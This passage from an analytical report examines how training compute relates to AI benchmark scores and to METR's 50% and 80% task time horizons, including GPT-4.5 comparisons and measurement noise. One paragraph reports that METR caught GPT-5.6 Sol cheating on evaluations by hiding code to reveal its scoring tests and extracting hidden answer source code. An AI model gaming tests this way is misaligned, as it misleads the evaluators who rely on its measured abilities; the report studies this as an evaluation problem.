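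The shallower slope in the upper half is still uncertain. Most of the proprietary models whose compute is guessed are in that half, and random errors in compute make a fitted line too shallow. If some MMLU-Pro questions have wrong answer keys, no model can reach 100%, and scores will level off even when expressed as log-odds. However, the team's main conclusions held when it left out the models with guessed compute.

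The MIT team repeated its analysis on MATH Level 5 with broadly similar results, but models varied much more in how efficiently they used compute. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as much on MATH Level 5. The team suggests that some developers may have targeted mathematics. A trend line through mathematics scores is therefore a poor guide to how compute affects reasoning.

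### What a ceiling does to the curve

Suppose a model starts at 50% on MMLU-Pro and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies its odds of answering correctly by 2.2, the average slope for that benchmark. Each increase then adds fewer points than the last because the score can't exceed 100%, even though compute contributes as much as before.

| Compute | Score | Gain in points | Nines | Gain in nines |
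|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | | 0.30 | |
| 10 | 68.8% | 18.8 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 82.9% | 14.1 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 91.4% | 8.5 | 1.07 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 95.9% | 4.5 | 1.39 | 0.32 |

The gain in points falls by three quarters, while the gain in nines grows towards 0.34.

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, argues from MMLU-Pro scores that larger models are no longer worth their cost. His main figure, that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only 1 to 2 points, applies to only part of his curve. He also gives gains per tenfold increase of about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. To illustrate diminishing returns, he calculates that a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 90% and 5.6 times as much to reach 95%.

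The five-point rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of failures. The odds of a right answer go from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a gain of 0.32 in base-10 log-odds over three quarters of an order of magnitude of compute. That is 0.43 per tenfold increase in compute, more than the average of 0.34 across the 809 models. Measured in nines, the gain is about 0.4 per tenfold increase.

Shukla's estimate of how fast returns decline has the same problem. He finds that the gain in points shrinks by a factor of 3.6 with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain would shrink at the same rate if each tenfold increase cut the failure rate by a factor of 3.6, taking it towards zero, and reliability would then rise by a steady 0.55 nines each time. The shrinking gains would reflect a real limit only if scores had a ceiling below 100%. Shukla's curve does level off near 95%, but that part of the curve is a projection.

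He also based the curve on only two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about ten times that. Anthropic has not published a compute figure for Claude, and Epoch AI puts Llama 3 70B at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would leave almost no difference in compute between the two. He took his exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who apply it to the number of parameters. The exponent for reducible loss as a function of compute is only about half as large, so his curve flattens too soon.

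### An index without a ceiling

Combining tests of different difficulty avoids the ceiling, because harder tests can still separate models that have outgrown the easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index works this way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is a slope that depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The function σ turns log-odds into a percentage, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted all three quantities to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using compute data. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results to a scale with no maximum, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has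 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

To find the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues fitted

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. They estimated *k* separately in three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models in one generation share a training recipe. The values were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 0.39 units of capability. On the public scale, that is about 9 points, with a range of 7 to 11 across the three generations.

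The lowest value came from the most recent generation, Llama 3.1. Its three models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, score 115, 125 and 129 on Epoch AI's index. If all three were trained on the same amount of text, the gain per tenfold increase in compute is about 11 points between the first two models and only 5 between the last two. This suggests diminishing returns on a scale with no ceiling, although the 90% interval for the 70B model, 120 to 127, is wide enough to be consistent with no slowdown. Ho and colleagues also distrust the estimate from this generation.

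The index can't show whether reasoning improves more slowly than other abilities. Each benchmark has its own slope, so a reasoning test on which models improve slowly gets a small *α* and still fits the formula. A small *α* may also just mean that the test mixes easy and very hard questions. Differences between raw slopes, such as the 12 points on GPQA and the 17 on MATH, may likewise reflect the mix of questions rather than the ability being tested.

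Ho and colleagues also found that the index predicts METR's time horizons fairly well. By their formula, a tenfold increase in compute makes the time horizon about four times as long. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, estimates a fivefold increase.

### Tasks that do not follow a law

A line through average scores can hide tasks on which larger models do not improve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had predicted task performance from pretraining loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow the expected law. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied too much to predict, showed no trend or suddenly jumped.

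Small changes in method could change the result. Scores on the question-answering test CommonsenseQA rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a predictable trend in another, which differed in the number of answer choices it gave models, among other things. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better. Lourie and colleagues caution that their findings apply to current practice and that better techniques may overcome the problem. Some of the 28 irregular tasks showed large improvements that were hard to extrapolate, so the 39% is not the share of tasks on which scale helps.

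A team at Apple replied that benchmark scores are predictable after all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and skipped loss altogether, relating accuracy *Q* directly to compute:

−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵃ

Both *A* and *a* differ between benchmarks. The team fitted the law to smaller models and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. A more flexible formula that allows the curve to bend had a slightly larger average error, 2.5 points, but did better on half of the benchmarks.

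Under this law, when accuracy is close to 100%, the failure rate falls as a power of compute, because −ln *Q* is then almost equal to the failure rate. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same number of nines. The same form of law also fit results on factual questions, code and mathematics. But Krajewski and colleagues assumed in their main analysis that accuracy can reach 100%, and their largest training run used less than 1/500 of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

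The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks and kept the training recipe and the ratio of text to parameters fixed, while Lourie and colleagues used a broader set of tasks and compared different setups. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) draws a similar distinction, citing other research in which pretraining loss corresponded to capability across model sizes and architectures as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Released models from different developers never meet this condition.

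### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet. Unlike o1, it did not reason at length before answering, so it is one of the few models that show the effect of more pretraining alone at the scale Douglas had in mind.

People often say that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) gives no figure. It mentions more compute and data as well as "architecture and optimization innovations", and says that every new order of magnitude of compute brings novel capabilities. The firmest statement is from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left in 2024 and tried the model for a few days before its release. He wrote that it "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4" (quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* mentions estimates of the same size, perhaps from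 five times the parameters and twice the data, but notes that no released numbers support them. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* infers "possibly 10x" from OpenAI's remark about orders of magnitude. The figure is plausible, but these sources may not be independent.

The MIT regression uses lifearchitect.ai's estimate that GPT-4.5 was trained with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 190 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. With this figure, the growth in compute predicts a larger rise in MMLU-Pro scores from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 than actually occurred, so GPT-4.5 looks unusually inefficient. If GPT-4.5 instead used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, the same slope predicts only about three quarters of the actual rise, and most of the apparent inefficiency disappears. An overestimate would also help explain the shallow slope among large models, because one point placed too far to the right can flatten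 the whole line.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o on several tests. One, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions that are hard to answer from memory. Another, SWE-bench Verified, is a checked selection of software bugs from SWE-bench. The table converts the published scores to failure rates and gives log-odds in base 10.

| Test | GPT-4o failures | GPT-4.5 failures | Reduction in failures | Nines gained | Log-odds gained |
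|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 61.8% | 37.5% | 39% | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| GPQA (science) | 46.4% | 28.6% | 38% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 90.7% | 63.3% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 69.3% | 62.0% | 11% | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Failure rates on SimpleQA's factual questions and GPQA's science questions fell by almost the same proportion. After correction for guessing, the log-odds gain on GPQA is 0.42, which also matches the gain on SimpleQA. On AIME, GPT-4.5 gained fewer nines than on either of those tests but far more in log-odds, because GPT-4o had solved so few of the problems. These results give no evidence that reasoning improved less than factual accuracy. The smallest gain was on SWE-bench, the test closest to an agent's work.

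However, SimpleQA is an imperfect measure of reliability. A wrong answer often means that the model never learned the fact, whereas Douglas was talking about models that fail at things they can usually do. OpenAI also reports that the share of SimpleQA questions on which the model made something up fell from 61.8% to 37.1% with GPT-4.5. For both models, this share and the share of right answers add up to almost exactly 100%, so GPT-4.5 improved almost entirely by knowing more rather than by admitting when it did not know.

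The comparison with GPT-4o also doesn't isolate the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4o came out more than a year after GPT-4, and Epoch AI lists its training compute as unknown. It presumably benefited from better methods, so GPT-4.5's gains over it in the table may be smaller than a tenfold increase would bring with methods held fixed. GPT-4.5 also had improved methods, which would make the gains larger.

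On Epoch AI's index, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-4.5 scores 138, a rise of 11 points when calculated from unrounded scores. If a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points, two years of better methods account for only 2. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year, which would be 14 points over the same period. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points in either direction, which is too little to explain the difference. Either compute added less than expected at this scale, or most of the progress in methods came from something GPT-4.5 lacked.

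The models that came next support the second explanation. In OpenAI's own comparison, o3-mini, a model trained to reason, scored 79.7% on GPQA, 87.3% on AIME and 61.0% on SWE-bench Verified, well ahead of GPT-4.5 on all three. But it answered only 15% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 62.5% for GPT-4.5. Reasoning training improved mathematics scores far more than the extra pretraining did, but it didn't give the model the knowledge that comes with size. Less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which matched GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index without reasoning training.

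Karpathy found GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 limited for such a large increase in compute. He recalled that people at an earlier hackathon had also struggled to find clear examples of GPT-4 doing better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI's human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of question. A person who tries a few prompts could easily miss failures dropping by more than a third.

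### Progress without more compute

GPT-5 makes it especially hard to attribute recent progress to training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because it focused on additional post-training, the stage after pretraining, for a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores 12 points higher on the index, so a line through these two models would show scores falling as compute increases.

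Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. In a later analysis, it puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 9 points, developers would have to multiply their compute by more than 30 every year to gain 14 points a year from compute alone.

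DeepSeek used RL to train R1 from V3, and R1's index score is 6.6 points higher. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, matching that gain through pretraining would take about five times as much compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that reasoning training gives about the same benefit as ten times the compute on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of AIME. Part of that benefit comes from the extra compute that reasoning models use while answering.

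Better algorithms and data have a similar effect. According to Ho and colleagues, these improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a sixth every year, although the estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. Even with constant training compute, capability would rise by 0.3 units a year, more than half of the 0.55 a year at the frontier. The MIT team, by contrast, attributes 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute and finds that shared advances in methods were worth only a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Its analysis makes compute look more important because it leaves out reasoning models, which account for much of the recent progress in Ho and colleagues' data, and relies on the very high compute estimate for GPT-4.5.

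Effective compute puts all these sources of progress on one scale, but researchers cannot use it to tell whether returns to compute diminish. To convert a gain from better methods into effective compute, they first have to assume how much capability raw compute adds (*k*). If they assume a lower return, matching the gain would take more compute, so the improvement in methods looks larger. In Ho and colleagues' data, the estimate of *k* from Llama 2 implies that methods improve fourfold every year, while the lower estimate from Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Steady progress per unit of effective compute may therefore only reflect how researchers calculated effective compute.

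*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, suggests that each tenfold increase in effective compute moves a model up by about 1.2 standard deviations relative to the people in a profession, and makes it somewhat faster and cheaper to run. One standard deviation takes someone from the median to the 84th percentile, a second to the 98th and a third to the 99.9th. The estimate is openly speculative, with "huge error bars".

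Some of the evidence comes from exams for which the spread of human scores is known. The post estimates that GPT-4 used 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. GPT-4's scores were higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus. The LSAT, a law school admission test, depends heavily on logical reasoning, so reasoning does not seem to have improved less than other skills. Results on AIME and in programming contests improved by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and by about one more from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, but the post only guesses that the increase from o1-preview to o1 was about as large. Comparisons with human brain size and with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggest larger gains, of 2 to 6 standard deviations per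 tenfold increase.

Redwood Research also estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. At 14 index points a year, that is about 12 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, slightly above Ho and colleagues' range for raw compute. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that the overall trend has continued, but neither separates the effect of compute from the effect of methods at the frontier.

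More compute estimates for 2026 models would help, but Costa's sample had none for that year's closed models, and the table Epoch AI publishes with its index lists scores and release dates but not compute. A future regression may also need to measure how efficiently developers use their data. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes a speaker from a discussion of the model's pretraining who expected the next stage of research to consist of "stacking data efficiency wins" of perhaps 10% or 20% each.

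## How long a task models finish at 50% and at 80% success

METR has measured time horizons for models released since 2019, using largely the same set of tasks. It estimates two horizons for each model: the length of task the model finishes with 50% success and the length it finishes with 80% success. Comparing how fast the two grow can show whether models are becoming more reliable at tasks they can already do or mainly becoming able to do longer ones.

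### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its 170 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine learning problems that take eight hours each.

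Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times their successful attempts took, and the researchers estimated the lengths of tasks that nobody had timed. Each model attempted each task about eight times. A program scored most of these attempts, and the researchers converted every result to a success or a failure.

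Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

success rate = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* is the steepness of the curve. As in the formula for Epoch AI's index, σ turns log-odds into a percentage. The horizon at any success rate *p* is then

horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

At 50% success the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so the horizon is shorter than *h*, and much shorter if the curve is shallow.

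A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours, a misreading that METR (2026) corrected in January. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

The task lengths also depend on which people METR times. When Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to make some fixes to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix, writing simple comments in ten files, took the staff less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. Models failed it in all 30 attempts. If every length is wrong by the same factor, however, both horizons change by that factor and the ratio between them stays the same.

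### What the gap between the horizons means

If the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace, the success curve shifts towards longer tasks without getting steeper. The model becomes more reliable at any fixed task length, but its 80% horizon stays the same fraction of its 50% horizon. It becomes more reliable relative to the longest tasks it can manage only if the 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon.

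If the 50% horizon *h* keeps doubling at a steady rate and the success curve keeps its shape, reliability on short tasks gains nines at a steady rate. For a task of length *t* much shorter than *h*, the failure rate is approximately (*t*/*h*)ᵝ, so adding a nine, which means cutting failures tenfold, requires a horizon 10^(1/*β*) times as long. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, *β* is ln 4/ln 5, or 0.86, and each added nine requires a horizon 14.5 times as long, or just under four doublings.

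The table applies this to a model with a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Its successor's 50% horizon is 14.5 times as long, at about 72 hours, and its curve is equally steep.

| Task length | Success, first model | Success, successor | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 50% | 90.9% | 0.74 |
| 1 hour | 80% | 97.6% | 0.91 |
| 10 minutes | 94.9% | 99.5% | 0.98 |
| 1 minute | 99.3% | 99.93% | 1.00 |

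On a task that the first model already completed almost every time, the successor gains a full nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9% success. If horizons double every seven months, this gain takes about 27 months, close to the two years per nine that Ord calculated from the half-life model.

The larger the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, the less each doubling of the horizon improves reliability. If the 50% horizon were ten times the 80% horizon instead of five times, one more nine of reliability would require a horizon 46 times as long, or five and a half doublings.

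### The two series

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025 and the 80% horizon every 204 days, a difference well within the margin of error. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. METR still describes the two trends as very similar, and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

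Later figures for individual models look less even. The o3 and GPT-5 values below are METR's, which tdo (2025) relayed on a forum in *tdko's Shortform*. The Claude Opus 4.5 values come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | Tasks and calculation | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Original suite, before the fix | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 times |
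| GPT-5 | Original suite, before the fix | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original suite, before the fix | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Larger suite, after the fix | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 times |

"The fix" is METR's March 2026 correction to its calculation. The last 80% value is calculated from METR's analysis of that month, which gives a noise-adjusted horizon of 1 h 16 min, 9% above the ordinary one.

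Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the newer model could finish much longer tasks half the time but was hardly more reliable on tasks of about half an hour.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's 80% horizon is reported as 3 h 06 min, but this is unconfirmed. If it is right, the 50% horizon is at least five times as long, and it could be much longer because 16 hours is only a lower bound.

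The pace of growth depends heavily on the starting date and the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks, and compared it with the original suite.

| Period | 50% doubling time, original suite | 50% doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

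The first row of the right-hand column reuses the original results for models released before 2023. All these figures predate the fix, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, so the fix barely changes the pace.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months and that models like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the 50% horizon stays five times as long as the 80% horizon, that pace would add a nine of reliability about every 14 months. But Faisal's figures are second-hand,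 and the headline trend does not show whether the gap between the two horizons has changed.

### Whether the gap has widened

Part of the apparent widening came from METR's earlier calculation, which penalised steep curves and so made every curve a little too shallow. This error lowered the 80% horizons of all models and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest, which exaggerated the gap for the models where it seemed to grow.

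Claude Opus 4.6's task length at 50% success is still about ten times its length at 80% after the fix, but noise in the task lengths can also produce a wide gap. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. These errors flatten the success curve, because some tasks labelled as 20 minutes take an hour, which adds failures at the short end, and some labelled as 12 hours take only four, which adds successes at the long end.

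To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and used several curves to extrapolate back to zero noise. The results imply these gaps for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Curve | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 10.3 times | 6.0 times |
| Standard curve, with success capped at 99.5% | 8.8 times | 5.0 times |
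| Weibull curve | 9.9 times | 5.5 times |
| Standard curve, same steepness for every model | 5.2 times | 5.2 times |

After the correction, the 50% horizon is five or six times as long as the 80% horizon on all four curves, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models. METR warns against relying too much on the corrected horizons, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the 50% horizon.

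The curve in the last row provides a more direct test. If the curves for all models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, are equally steep, then all the models have the same gap. METR fitted each curve with one family of similar tasks left out, then used it to predict the model's results on that family. Curves with a common steepness gave the best predictions, and letting each model have its own steepness made them worse, so differences in the measured gap are probably mostly noise. There could still be a small trend, but these data give little reason to believe that the gap is narrowing or widening.

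However, a flatter curve can reflect real unreliability. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the standard curve shallower. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Some of the failures may be due to faulty tasks, but any genuine lapses are the missing nines Douglas was talking about, and corrections should not remove them.

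### Why the extremes are hard to measure

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks. A model that is 99% reliable should fail about one of 100 short tasks, so a single broken task that no model can pass would double its apparent failure rate. Kwa and colleagues note that even a 95% horizon requires a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors.

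For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of its tasks and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained an error, or a model could easily get a good score without doing the work. On the new suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

Time Horizon 1.1 has so few long tasks that a handful of results can change a strong model's horizon. It includes 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them, and no task is longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min when tasks with public solutions are excluded, almost entirely because these include a few machine learning problems that it did well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR suspects that the model is good at that kind of task.

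*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is nearly the increase needed for another nine in the example above. The trend is more certain than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

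Cheating also makes the time horizon harder to measure. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these runs. Counting a cheating run as a success inflates the horizon, while counting it as a failure can make the model look unreliable on a task it might have solved without cheating.

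### Tasks that are harder to score

METR's tasks are mostly clean, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources or mistakes that cannot be undone, with one point for each factor present. Each point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. But progress was just as fast on messier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the cleaner and the messier half. None of the tasks scored more than 8 out of 16, whereas writing a good research paper would score 9 to 15.

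The November update added tests of work that depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer time horizons therefore apply to tasks whose results can be checked.

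Naam makes a stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using OpenAI's data on its own employees' work, he finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. Four months is a short period, and employees may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold down the measured horizon. But the data come from actual work, so they are a serious reason not to assume that the rate of improvement on METR's tasks applies to other tasks.

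### Constant or falling failure rates

The half-life model assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. It predicts that, for every agent, the task length at 50% success is ln 0.5/ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times the length at 80% success. Kwa and colleagues measured a larger gap, of four to six times.

A Weibull curve can match these gaps if its exponent *k* is between 0.63 and 0.82, within the range Hamilton found for the best models. But errors in the task lengths also make the curve shallower, which can make the risk of failure seem to fall during a task. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's Weibull results imply a *k* of about 0.49 before correcting for this noise and 0.66 after, so noise may account for a third of the apparent departure from a constant failure rate.

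METR also compared how well the curves predicted results on unseen tasks. The Weibull curve did about as well as the standard curve and worse than the curve with a shared steepness, so the comparison doesn't particularly support falling failure rates as an explanation.

Results on repeated attempts are clearer evidence against the simplest half-life model. GPT-5's 50% horizon on the original suite was about 2 h 17 min. On tasks 90 minutes to three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of the same length carried the same risk of failure, GPT-5 would succeed in 63% of attempts at 90-minute tasks, and would succeed six times out of six on only about 7% of them. Both figures would be lower for longer tasks. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

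Zhao's proof implies that the failure rate could still be constant within each task. But the mixture changes what a 50% horizon means for reliability, because the uncertainty is more about which tasks a model can do than about whether it will succeed on a given attempt.

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. The model in the worked example has horizons of five hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. The standard curve through those two points gives a 99% horizon of 87 seconds, while a Weibull curve gives 44 seconds. The half-life model cannot fit both points, but with the same 50% horizon it gives more than four minutes.

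### From dates to compute

All the doubling times above measure progress per month, whereas Douglas's claim concerns each tenfold increase in training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) connects the two through a simple rule:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute grows half as fast as before, horizons take twice as long to double. The study estimates the past ratio between the two growth rates from OpenAI's models alone, because OpenAI has the most data on both. It bases future compute on the company's own spending forecasts up to 2030.

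In this forecast, a compute slowdown delays milestones at 80% success more than the same milestones at 50%. The 50% horizon reaches any given length earlier, while compute is still growing fast, and more of the 80% horizon's growth to that length has to happen after the slowdown. If the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon reaches the same length 2.3 doublings later. A slowdown could therefore delay high reliability more even if high and low reliability respond to compute in exactly the same way.

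The rule is useful for forecasting but does not measure the return to compute, because it effectively treats all past horizon growth as the result of compute, including the part that came from better methods. Suppose horizons grow tenfold in a year while training compute grows fourfold. The same trend line would fit two different explanations. If compute caused all the growth, a tenfold increase in compute would lengthen horizons 46-fold. If better methods alone would have lengthened horizons fourfold that year, compute accounts for only a 2.5-fold increase, and ten times the compute would lengthen horizons less than fivefold.

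Kwa and colleagues thought the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 might come from RL that trains models to carry out long sequences of actions, and that this might be a one-time boost. They expected limits on compute to slow the growth somewhat, and better algorithms to offset part of the slowdown.

METR's study of Anthropic provides more recent evidence against crediting progress to compute alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its findings from November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of Epoch AI's index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. The study used a benchmark index rather than time horizons,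 but a trend line through time horizons wouldn't isolate the effect of compute either.

Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute makes horizons about four times as long. Their estimate is better suited to the question because its compute component comes from comparing Llama models within a generation. At that rate, compute would have to grow 46-fold a year for horizons to grow tenfold a year. Kwa and colleagues cite a doubling of training compute every 6 to 10 months, or about 2.3-fold to fourfold a year, so compute alone is unlikely to explain the recent pace.

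If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, making both four times as long adds about 0.52 nines of reliability, the unit Douglas uses, on a long-mastered task. By this estimate, that is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, so the hundredfold increase between GPT generations would add about one nine. The least certain step is the conversion from index scores to horizons, because it relies on models that also differ in their training for agent tasks. A larger model with no more of that training might gain less.

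METR's single-step tasks allow a rough check because the earliest models took the same easy tasks as later ones. GPT-2 failed 60% of them, a stand-in for GPT-3 failed 35%, a stand-in for GPT-3.5 failed 5%, and GPT-4 failed 2%. With Ord's figure of about 70 times as much compute per generation, these rates imply a gain of 0.13 nines per tenfold increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 0.67 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 also benefited from better training methods, and most of the drop in failures after GPT-3 had already occurred by GPT-3.5. Later models in the original study completed 97% to 100% of these tasks, which leaves too few failures to tell whether the gains continued.

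## Repeated-run tests of consistency, robustness and calibration

An average score does not show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never the rest, while another has an 80% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Both average 80%. People can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does. Researchers have to run each task several times to tell the two apart.

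### Success on every attempt

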